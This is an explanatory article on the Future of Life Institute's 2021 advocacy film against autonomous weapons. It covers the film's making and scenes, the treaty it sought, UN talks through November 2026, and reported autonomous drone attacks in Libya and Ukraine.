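# Slaughterbots – if human: kill(): the 2021 film against autonomous weapons

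## What is the film, and how did it come to be made?

*Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* is a short fictional film about weapons that choose and kill people without a human decision. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, released it on 30 November 2021 as the sequel to its 2017 film, *Slaughterbots*. Both are works of advocacy. FLI wants a treaty against such weapons, and it released the sequel just before a United Nations meeting in Geneva where governments could have agreed to negotiate one.

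Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, co-founded FLI in 2014. The institute gives research grants, runs educational projects and lobbies the UN, the US government and the European Union. The Geneva meeting was the Sixth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. They normally hold a Review Conference every five years, where they set the treaty's further work. The policy in the film comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that plays a leading part in developing the laws of war. In 2021, the ICRC recommended new binding rules on autonomous weapons.

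### Autonomous weapons and remotely piloted drones

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after a person has activated it. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system". A remotely piloted drone is different because its operator, who may sit thousands of kilometres away, watches through the aircraft's camera, picks the target and decides to strike.

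The robotics site Rocking Robots, reporting on the sequel, relays the campaign's account of how an autonomous weapon would kill. Before launch, somebody programs the weapon with a "target profile", a description of whom to attack. The weapon then searches its surroundings with sensors and compares what they detect with the profile, for instance by face recognition. When the software finds a match, the weapon fires without anyone checking whether the match is correct.

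In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Stuart Russell, the computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who originated the first film, compares this to a chess program. People write the program and press "start", but they do not decide its moves. The program soon reaches positions that no one has seen before and calculates its own moves from there. An autonomous weapon works in the same way, without needing malice or self-awareness. Whoever launches it cannot know exactly what it will strike, because that depends on what its camera records later.

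FLI uses the word "slaughterbot" only for autonomous weapons that target people. The campaigners do not object to autonomy alone. Neither Russell nor the ICRC wants to outlaw missile defence systems, which already fire at missiles without waiting for a person.

### Why Russell turned to film

Russell came to the subject in February 2013, when the campaign group Human Rights Watch emailed him to ask for his support for a ban on "killer robots". He had worked on AI for decades and on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty for more than ten years. His first idea was a professional code under which computer scientists would not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans. He later described in an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology* how little influence this kind of good sense had in arms control.

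In 2015 the CCW invited Russell to Geneva as an AI expert. He explained what autonomy means, went through the parts that an autonomous weapon needs, and argued that all of them already existed. He then discussed the reasons for and against a ban. Human Rights Watch had stressed mistakes, such as a robot shooting a child who is holding a toy gun. Russell came to think this emphasis was a strategic error, because American and British delegations could reply that automated targeting would make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians. The debate would then be about error rates.

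In his own argument, Russell assumed that the weapons would work well, and he appealed to the self-interest of states. He reasoned that a weapon without a human operator can be far smaller and cheaper than a tank or a soldier with a gun. A quadcopter (a small aircraft with four rotors) could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish and still kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. A factory could make them cheaply, and a shipping container might hold a million. Since no weapon would need its own supervisor, an attacker could send them all at once. Russell concluded that autonomous weapons would become cheap, selective weapons of mass destruction, and that the great powers had as much to fear from them as anyone else.

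The talk made Russell popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela. The Americans and the British were displeased, and he suspects that they wanted to keep their military lead over any rival that might develop AI weapons. In July 2015 he and other researchers launched an open letter calling for a ban. It drew 4,667 signatures from AI researchers and nearly 27,000 from other people, and even the *Financial Times* supported it, but it did not bring the governments that mattered any closer to a treaty.

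Russell thought part of the trouble was that newspapers kept illustrating the subject with the robots of the *Terminator* films. This led readers to think of autonomous weapons as science fiction and to worry about the wrong thing, that software like Skynet, the system that runs the robots in those films, would become conscious and turn on humanity. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell recalled a very senior Defense Department official who assured him, with a straight face, that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell reckoned that if this official did not understand the concern, probably nobody else did, and that a video would at least make clear what the researchers were talking about.

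### The film of 2017

Russell wrote a one-page outline and happened to meet people who could produce it. He told Crowder that not much of the outline survived. The production company, Space Digital, at MediaCityUK in the north of England, wrote and revised the script and came up with the film's best-known device, a chief executive on a stage. FLI then supplied the money. Space Digital's account of the beginning is a little different. In MediaCityUK's *Space Digital produces US hit short film ‘Slaughterbots’*, FLI approached the company directly. The director, Stewart Sugg, also describes the film as an FLI commission on his page *VIRAL SHORT*. Russell may have had the idea before FLI took it up, in which case both versions could be true.

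The film runs for 7 minutes and 47 seconds and has two storylines. In the first, the head of a fictional arms maker, StratoEnergetics, presents a palm-sized drone with face recognition and a small explosive charge. It dodges attempts to catch it and blows open a mannequin's skull. He tells his audience that a $25 million order would be enough to kill half a city. In the second, others have obtained the weapon, and unknown attackers kill members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. Russell appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists and that there is little time to act.

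The crew shot the film at Hertfordshire University and in Peterborough and Edinburgh. All the drones are computer-generated, including the one that sits in the executive's hand. Space Digital created them as part of about 150 effects shots.

The film's makers had been calling the weapons "drones" for want of a better word. This annoyed American officials, because the United States did not want its remotely piloted aircraft drawn into talks about a ban. So the makers collected ten or fifteen names that people might use for the weapons once they were common. One was "Slaughterbots", which Russell thinks came from the production team. FLI still uses the word, for example in the title of its 2025 video *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them*.

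The film premiered in Geneva on 13 November 2017. *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), written for FLI, reports that Russell presented it at an event held by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, alongside a CCW meeting of more than 70 countries. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI made the opposite mistake and thought the executive's sales pitch was real. Russell's impression, for which he gives no count, is that stills from the film gradually began to replace the Terminator in press illustrations, as he had hoped.

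It is less clear how many people saw the film. MediaCityUK reported over 400,000 YouTube views on its initial release, and Russell later wrote of millions. *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), the Future of Life Institute's press release for the sequel, claims over 70 million. The institute does not say which platforms it counted, and the total may well include copies that other people posted.

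The same release credits the 2017 film with "awards at Cannes", without naming them. This probably refers to the Cannes Corporate Media & TV Awards, a yearly competition for corporate films, online media and documentaries, rather than the film festival. Space Digital won a silver award there earlier in 2017, but it cannot have been for *Slaughterbots*, which had not yet come out. The film may have won an award the following year, when the competition honoured 201 productions, but the organisers' announcement lists only some fifteen of the winning companies, and Space Digital is not among them (Cannes Corporate Media & TV Awards, 2018). FLI's claim remains unconfirmed.

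### A sequel in seven weeks

By 2021 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) believed that autonomous weapons had appeared on a battlefield, and that this answered the critics who had called the first film unrealistic. According to its campaign page, *If Human*, the first film warned of what was coming and the second "shows the world that autonomous weapons have arrived".

FLI went back to the same producers, who now traded in Manchester as Space Film & VFX. Matthew Nelson, the managing director, says in Prolific North's *Space Film & VFX releases sequel to viral film Slaughterbots* that the schedule was tight. The company developed the script, shot in Hungary, Dubai and the UK, and finished the editing and visual effects in seven weeks. Judging by the release date, work is unlikely to have begun much before mid-October, and the film could not be delayed because the Review Conference was in December.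 Neither FLI's release nor Prolific North's report credits a director or a writer.

Two longer videos followed in December, and *Special Newsletter* (Jones, 2021) described them to FLI's subscribers. One is an interview in which Emilia Javorsky, who led FLI's work on autonomous weapons, explains the film's intentions and policy goals, Russell covers what the weapons can do and why even well-meaning states would lose by using them, and Tegmark relates the subject to the good and bad uses of technology more broadly. The other is a panel discussion whose speakers included Tegmark, Russell, Richard Moyes of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Maya Brehm of the ICRC. All four came from organisations or campaigns that want binding rules, so viewers of the panel would not have heard the case against a treaty from anyone who believes it.

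### The scenes and their real models

The sequel cuts between fictional news clips, whereas the first film follows one invention from its launch on stage to its use in the streets. Axios, in *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons*, called the result "horrific" and described drones and armed robots that use face recognition to find and kill political protesters and police, help to rob banks and assassinate scientists. David Hambling (2021), in *‘If Human, Kill’* in *Forbes*, matched four of the scenes to recent events and products.

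A weapon inside a parked car shoots voters at a polling station. Hambling compares this weapon with the gun that killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, on 27 November 2020. That killing also resembles the film's attacks on scientists. According to Engadget's *Israel reportedly used a remote-controlled gun to assassinate an Iranian scientist*, citing the *New York Times*, Israel had mounted a machine gun on a roadside pickup truck. AI assisted the gun, but a distant operator fired it over a satellite link when Fakhrizadeh's car approached. The gun was not autonomous, because a person chose the target and when to fire.

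Four-legged robots with assault rifles carry out the bank robbery. They are based on a robot dog with a sniper rifle that had recently been in the news. Hambling notes that this robot dog was not autonomous.

In another clip, a drone hits an aircraft on the ground. Hambling points to "real-life events in Saudi Arabia" but doesn't give a date or say how the attackers guided their drones. The guidance method matters for the comparison because a drone that flies to coordinates entered by a person does not select its own target, so it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon even though it has no pilot.

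The last of the four is the attack on a nightclub by quadcopters full of explosives. Hambling likens them to models developed in the United Arab Emirates and shown at a recent arms fair. He does not say how those models find their targets, and a product on display is also weaker evidence than a weapon in use.

So the film's hardware resembled weapons in the news in 2020 and 2021, but its autonomy was mostly added for the film. Hambling does not trace any scene to a confirmed autonomous attack, though he says such drones "may already have been used in Libya". In its release, FLI states without qualification that slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield.

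Between the attacks, fictional developers and military leaders defend the technology. They call it purely military, promise regime change "without body bags" and see no risk that it will fall into the wrong hands. The massacres shown around these scenes contradict them. Nobody on screen explains which states deserve trust with such weapons, or how those states would keep them from armed groups. The weapons work almost perfectly. They distinguish adults from children and armed people from unarmed, which fits Russell's view that the danger lies in weapons that do what their users want.

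The film ends with a way out, a treaty along the lines of the ICRC's recommendation, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

### The title as a line of code

"if human: kill()" imitates code in Python, a widely used programming language. The word "if" introduces a condition, and the computer carries out the instruction after the colon when that condition holds. The empty brackets after "kill" tell it to run a procedure of that name. The line therefore means that if the object in view is a human, the computer should run the procedure for killing.

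The line of code in the title, "if human: kill()", is too simple to describe a real weapon, which would check for a match with some target profile, such as a particular face or a uniform. The title conveys how much the line leaves out, including any step where a person looks at the case and can refuse, and any test for whether the human is a soldier, a voter or someone trying to surrender.

Russell had used code to make a related point in 2017. He told Crowder that Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software contains the loop "for i = 1 to 1 billion, do". Once a machine can kill without a person involved, he argued, an attacker can likewise kill more people just by buying more hardware.

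### From one weapon to many

The first film centres on that loop and follows one type of weapon through one course of events. A company sells tiny drones in bulk, somebody gets hold of them, and the horror comes from how many there are. In the sequel, soldiers, robbers and unidentified attackers use a gun in a car, robots on legs and several kinds of flying machine. Tegmark told Axios that the film's weapons would mainly "be used by civilians on civilians", and that they worried him because anything so small and cheap can spread.

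This argument differs from the one Russell took to Geneva, and the two are not fully consistent. Asked in 2017 about weapons in private hands, he told Crowder that someone who makes only a few dozen "may as well have human pilots", who were then still more effective, and that autonomy becomes necessary only for attacks with tens of thousands of weapons. Most of the sequel's attackers need far fewer. A gang could steer its own robots through a bank, for example. Autonomy matters in these scenes only if the weapons have become so common that a small group can buy them ready-made and use them without skilled pilots. The sequel assumes that they have, although its officials insist to the end that this will not happen.

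## What did the film ask governments to do, and what have they done?

In its November 2021 release, the Future of Life Institute called for a new international treaty along the lines the ICRC had recommended that May, above all a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Governments have not agreed to such a treaty. In November 2026, after five more years of talks, the members of the CCW gave themselves another two years to draft "an instrument" and left open whether it will be binding.

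### What the ICRC recommended

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Under the laws of war, a commander has to judge before an attack whether it will hit soldiers or civilians, and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. Commanders cannot judge this if they cannot foresee how the weapon will behave. A clear example would be a weapon that keeps learning after its release and so changes how it picks targets.

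The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. It objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to a machine process. It also worries that software may not recognise soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, whom the law protects. Because the ban would cover use as well as design, it would apply to a drone built to find trucks once somebody set it to find pedestrians.

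All other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits. The ICRC suggests that states confine them to targets that are military by nature, restrict the duration, area and scale of their use, and keep them away from civilians. It also suggests requiring human supervisors who can step in and switch them off. A warship's missile defence system could meet all these conditions.

Most of the film is about the ban on targeting people. Its weapons do what their users want, so a ban on unpredictable weapons would hardly apply to them. The ban on targeting people would not cover the drone that hits an aircraft on the ground, because its target is an object. If the aircraft was military and the attack took place in a war, the ICRC's rules might permit the attack.

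FLI did not ask for a ban on all military AI. The ICRC's rules would still let armies use AI to plan supply routes, sort satellite images or steady a drone whose operator chooses the target. In the release, Javorsky described the aim as a "clear red line that AI must never decide to kill people", which is broader than the treaty FLI endorsed. The ICRC would restrict rather than ban autonomous weapons that target objects such as tanks, even though destroying a tank usually kills its crew.

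### Would such a treaty prevent the attacks in the film?

A treaty binds the states that join it, but many of the sequel's killers are robbers or unidentified attackers. Their killings are already murder, so a treaty would add little to the laws against them. It could help only by making the weapons hard to get.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, doubted that it would. His article *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017, a month after the first film. Scharre expected defences to cope with small drones. He also argued that terrorists could build their own weapons whatever states had signed, and that a ban might not cover the weapons in the film. Those weapons hit the people they are meant to hit, whereas much of the law on weapons is directed at those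 that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

The ICRC's recommendation, made four years later, largely deals with the point about discriminate weapons, because it would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people, however accurately. Terrorists who build their own weapons are harder to deal with.

Tegmark answers that states have outlawed biological weapons even though a determined group could still try to make them. He also argues that manufacturers can vet their buyers. Some companies may be willing to go further, since by 2021 more than 250 organisations had signed FLI's pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Javorsky also cites the ban on biological weapons, which she credits with helping to keep biology associated with curing diseases, and she wants the same for AI.

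Russell and Tegmark, with Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn of FLI, replied to Scharre in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2018. They pointed out that earlier treaties have curbed whole classes of weapons even though they did not stop every violation.

That history is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin. It then made sarin, a nerve agent, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995. So a private group with money and chemists can produce a forbidden weapon, but Aum Shinrikyo killed far fewer people than a state's stockpile could have.

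Drone parts are also easier to get than germs and nerve agents, which supports Scharre's argument. Anyone can buy the aircraft, camera and small computer, and face recognition software is free. Only the explosive is hard to get. Vetting buyers works best for goods with few innocent uses, and quadcopters have many.

A private group cannot easily build such weapons by the hundred thousand, because that takes factories, which a treaty can restrict. A ban would therefore be most effective against the danger Russell raised in Geneva, a shipping container full of cheap weapons. It would do much less to prevent the sequel's bank robbery or an attack with a single gun in a parked car.

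A treaty's effect would also depend on what it forbids. If it banned only the use of the weapons, states could still stockpile and sell them. There is a precedent for a wider ban, since the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons forbids transferring them to anyone as well as using them. The CCW applies to wars, including civil wars, but not to riots and similar disturbances. A new CCW protocol might therefore not apply when a government uses autonomous weapons against protesters, who are among the film's victims.

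### Russell's compromise

In his 2022 essay, Russell describes a smaller ban that the great powers might accept. It would cover only small antipersonnel weapons and is modeled on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams in wars among themselves. They reasoned that an ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action, so a bullet that explodes inside the body adds suffering without any military benefit. Heavier shells, which armies needed against guns and wagons, remained legal. The weight limit was a simple way to separate projectiles meant for people from those meant for equipment.

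A similar limit for autonomous weapons would let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks, aircraft and submarines, but would remove the very small, cheap weapons that worry Russell most. Inspectors could also check a weapon's size more easily than its software.

Russell's compromise falls short of what the ICRC recommends, because it would let states target people with autonomous weapons as long as the weapons were big enough. A manufacturer could build one just above the limit. The compromise also fits the 2017 film much better than its sequel, whose armed robots and gun in the car would probably be legal. The earlier limit, from 1868, did not hold very well. During the First World War, pilots fired small explosive bullets at aircraft and balloons, and states came to tolerate this.

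### From the film's release to September 2026

The Sixth Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021, two weeks after the film came out. Its prospects were already poor. The experts who were supposed to prepare a report for it had failed to agree on one, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. Earlier in December, the United States had rejected a binding treaty and proposed a voluntary code of conduct.

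The conference did not open treaty negotiations. It told the UN Group of Governmental Experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and gave the group ten days of meetings in 2022. The group's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) includes the wording of the decision but does not name the states that had opposed a treaty. The *New York Times* reported at the time that the opposition came from countries developing such weapons, most notably the United States and Russia.

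FLI was among the organisations that took part in the 2022 meetings of the UN Group of Governmental Experts, which recorded options ranging from a binding instrument to no further legal measures. Eleven governments, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a complete draft protocol. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea instead offered "principles and good practices". Peru, which Human Rights Watch had counted in 2020 among thirty states calling for a ban, did not sponsor the draft protocol but signed a joint paper with 22 other states. The group recommended continuing its work with more intensity.

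In November 2023, CCW members gave the experts the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts could set out what an agreement might contain, but not decide whether it would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a briefing (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

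Supporters of a treaty had also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Each autumn its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all UN members, votes on a draft resolution, and the full Assembly votes on it some weeks later.

| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
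| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has therefore stayed about level since 2023. Russia voted against the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2025 one.

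These resolutions are not binding, and voting for one does not mean supporting a treaty. In 2023 the Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect the views of governments, and in 2024 it arranged informal consultations in New York. Such requests are easy to support, which helps explain the large majorities. Guterres called in 2023 for a binding agreement by 2026.

The experts finished on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, their chair said they had adopted their report by consensus. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, described the result as a text defining these weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for binding rules, called the report "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block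 legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) and blamed the two countries.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Before governments met in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish within a year. ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric had also called for a legally binding instrument in August, as reported in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), delivered on the third day of the conference, the ICRC warned that states must act at once to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The idea is that a person must retain real judgement over each attack, but no treaty defines the phrase yet.

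Three members of the European Union were among the seven sponsors. The EU as a whole supported an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but left the legal form open, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). The same article, written before the final text was known, reports that the United States favoured further work by consensus towards a non-binding instrument. Russia did not yet want new rules in any form. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called it "premature" to develop restrictions or prohibitions.

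There is no official count of the states that wanted a treaty, because the CCW decides by consensus and does not vote. Midweek, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they are about three quarters of its 128 members. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, cites a similar figure from the Swiss broadcaster swissinfo, which reported that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban. A large majority clearly favoured negotiations, but the figure of 98 is the campaign's own tally.

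The majority could not use its numerical advantage. On the Monday, Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the EU's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that as a result the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, and governments talked informally for the whole week.

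Løvold gives the most detailed account of how delegates then weakened the text. By Thursday evening, they had put every operative part of the seven-state proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday afternoon, a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, a term nobody seemed to understand. Overnight it became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements".

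At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference accepted this version on Saturday, 21 November.

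Løvold has a stake in the matter, but others support the main points. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, confirmed in Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026) that some countries had rejected "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate". Rauf also attributes the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" to Russia. The UN's published draft report does not blame any government for the deadlock, as EconoTimes points out, so the official record is little help in deciding who blocked what.

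The 2021 conference had already asked the experts to elaborate "possible measures". In 2023 they were asked to elaborate the "elements of an instrument", and now the instrument itself. This is progress, though very slow. Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, spoke of a "significant achievement" but granted that one could see the glass as half empty, as most campaigners did. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, Tegmark complained that states thought it "sufficient to just talk about the issue" for a fourteenth year.

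These reports describe Tegmark as a campaigner and don't present him as the film's maker. No source credits *if human: kill()* with any of the steps since 2021, and the timing doesn't suggest that it influenced them. The conference that FLI hoped to sway ended without the treaty talks FLI wanted, and the later changes came from a process that began in 2014.

Thöni expects the coming talks to settle which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation. This resembles the ICRC's division into prohibitions and limits, but if the drafters ban only what existing law already rules out, an accurate weapon that kills the right person could remain legal, and the film's main demand would not be met. Any single state can still veto the result. Outside the CCW, the United States and China have agreed only on the narrower point that humans should keep control over the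 decision to use nuclear weapons, which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024.

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to make them elsewhere. Rauf thinks they are increasingly prepared to, though he expects them to wait and see what happens in 2027 and 2028 first. When the CCW failed earlier to ban antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions, willing governments wrote their own treaties, in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and five European states, including Finland and Poland, have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could include the complete ban on targeting people that FLI asked for and also cover production and sales, but it would probably not bind the states best able to build the weapons.

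## How realistic are the weapons and the attackers it shows?

The film's case for a treaty depends on three claims: engineers can build the weapons, the weapons can kill on a mass scale, and criminals and other civilians will get them. Events since 2021 largely support the first. Mass killing with these weapons remains a projection, and people still pilot most of the armed drones that cartels and militias use.

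### The report from Libya

When FLI stated in November 2021 that slaughterbots had already appeared in battle, the best-known evidence was a UN report on the civil war in Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described a 2020 offensive by the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter the size of a dinner plate that dives into its target and explodes. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. The panel said the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

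The word "or" leaves open the possibility that ordinary drones carried out all the attacks. The panel describes what the weapons could do without a link to an operator, but it identifies no occasion when they did it and does not report that an autonomous attack killed anyone. It mentions "significant casualties", but the phrase seems to refer to Haftar's air defence systems rather than his soldiers.

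Petra Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints an article from The Verge in which two researchers interpret the report differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the attackers used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that heavy artillery was also used in the fighting, so it is hard to say which weapon caused which casualties.

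The manufacturer, STM, advertised algorithms that respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc.", but after the UN report it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Neither statement is strong evidence, because STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate before the report and a political reason to play the weapon down afterwards.

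Campaigners were less cautious than the panel. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* presented the use of autonomous weapons as an established fact. Russell added the word "autonomously" when he wrote in 2022 that Kargus had hunted down retreating fighters. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes only a "possible use".

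FLI's statement is true only if "slaughterbot" means any autonomous weapon. The Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1980s, circles over an area for hours and dives at any air defence radar that switches on. It selects its own target, and the panel lists one among the weapons sent to Libya. But it attacks radars, and by 2021 nobody had shown that an autonomous weapon aimed at people had killed anyone on its own.

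### Autonomy in Ukraine and elsewhere

Better evidence has come from the war in Ukraine, although news reports often use "AI weapon" for different things. Some software only suggests targets. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) mentions one such system, which Israel has used in Gaza. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), American forces also use AI to detect, identify or rank targets, but a person decides whether to attack. Such software can greatly speed up a bombing campaign, but it does not make the weapons autonomous.

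Many drones in Ukraine have automatic guidance for what soldiers call the "last mile". These drones aren't autonomous weapons either, because a pilot chooses the target. Software then keeps the drone on course even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kramer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that both armies had this guidance in several models before the summer of 2026. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's article, the two sides had used machine vision at scale only for this kind of guidance.

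The best-documented attack that may have been autonomous took place in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators sent a small Russian drone, which looked like a model aeroplane, towards a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software was supposed to choose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

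Ukrainian investigators gave several reasons for calling it autonomous. The drones in this series of attacks had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that arrived together sent out no radio signals. They carried small commercial Nvidia computers. The computer in the fatal drone was not encrypted, so investigators could examine its stored terrain images and code showing which kinds of object it would attack. Almost all of this comes from one side in the war, though *New York Times* reporters photographed the computers in two other drones and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the attack, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

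Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, doubts that the drone was fully autonomous. He told Jacobin that people had decided to attack gas cylinders and picked the petrol station, which left the machine little to choose, and he compared it to the Harpy. However, the drone probably qualifies under the UN definition, since its software was meant to select the object to hit after launch. It was still not a slaughterbot in FLI's sense, because its targets were gas cylinders, not people.

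A reported test near the town of Chasiv Yar in 2024 comes closer to the film. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* first reported the claim in June 2026. If it is true, people have already died in the kind of attack that FLI described. But the claim comes from one drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Ukraine officially forbids its drones to select human targets in the final stage of an attack, though Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that officials and arms companies have discussed relaxing the rule. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has also said that Ukraine tested drones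 in Crimea that select their own targets, but nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

So engineers can now build weapons that need no pilot to find and attack a type of object. The drones in these reports are larger than the palm-sized ones of the 2017 film, and none is reported to have recognised a particular face.

### Can they kill on a mass scale?

Scharre, the former Pentagon official who criticised the first film, accepted that such drones were possible. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he objected to how quickly they led to mass killings worldwide in the film. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he found in the film: governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, there would be no effective defence, governments would fail to keep the drones from terrorists, and terrorists would be capable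 of large coordinated attacks. Scharre considered these assumptions questionable at best and "completely fanciful" at worst. He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or catch small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film.

Russell, Tegmark, Aguirre and Conn replied in January 2018 that they and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction". Russell had made the same argument in Geneva about weapons that need no pilots. He later added that such a war could grow smoothly from ten deaths to a hundred thousand. Unlike a nuclear war, which begins with an unmistakable step, it would have no obvious point at which other states would feel they had to intervene.

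Scharre replied in February in IEEE Spectrum's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), writing that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will react to it. He predicted that armed groups would launch larger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually with swarms of drones that coordinate with each other. He still thought it unlikely that such groups could reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

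This disagreement depends on the price of a drone and the share of drones that get through. Suppose an attacker spends a fixed sum on drones, and each drone that gets through kills a different person. The number of deaths is then the budget divided by the price of a drone, multiplied by the share that get through. The table uses a budget of $25 million, the price that the executive in the 2017 film quotes for killing half a city. The drone prices and shares are illustrative.

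| Price per drone | 50% get through | 10% get through | 1% get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 250,000 deaths | 50,000 deaths | 5,000 deaths |
| $500 | 25,000 deaths | 5,000 deaths | 500 deaths |
| $5,000 | 2,500 deaths | 500 deaths | 50 deaths |

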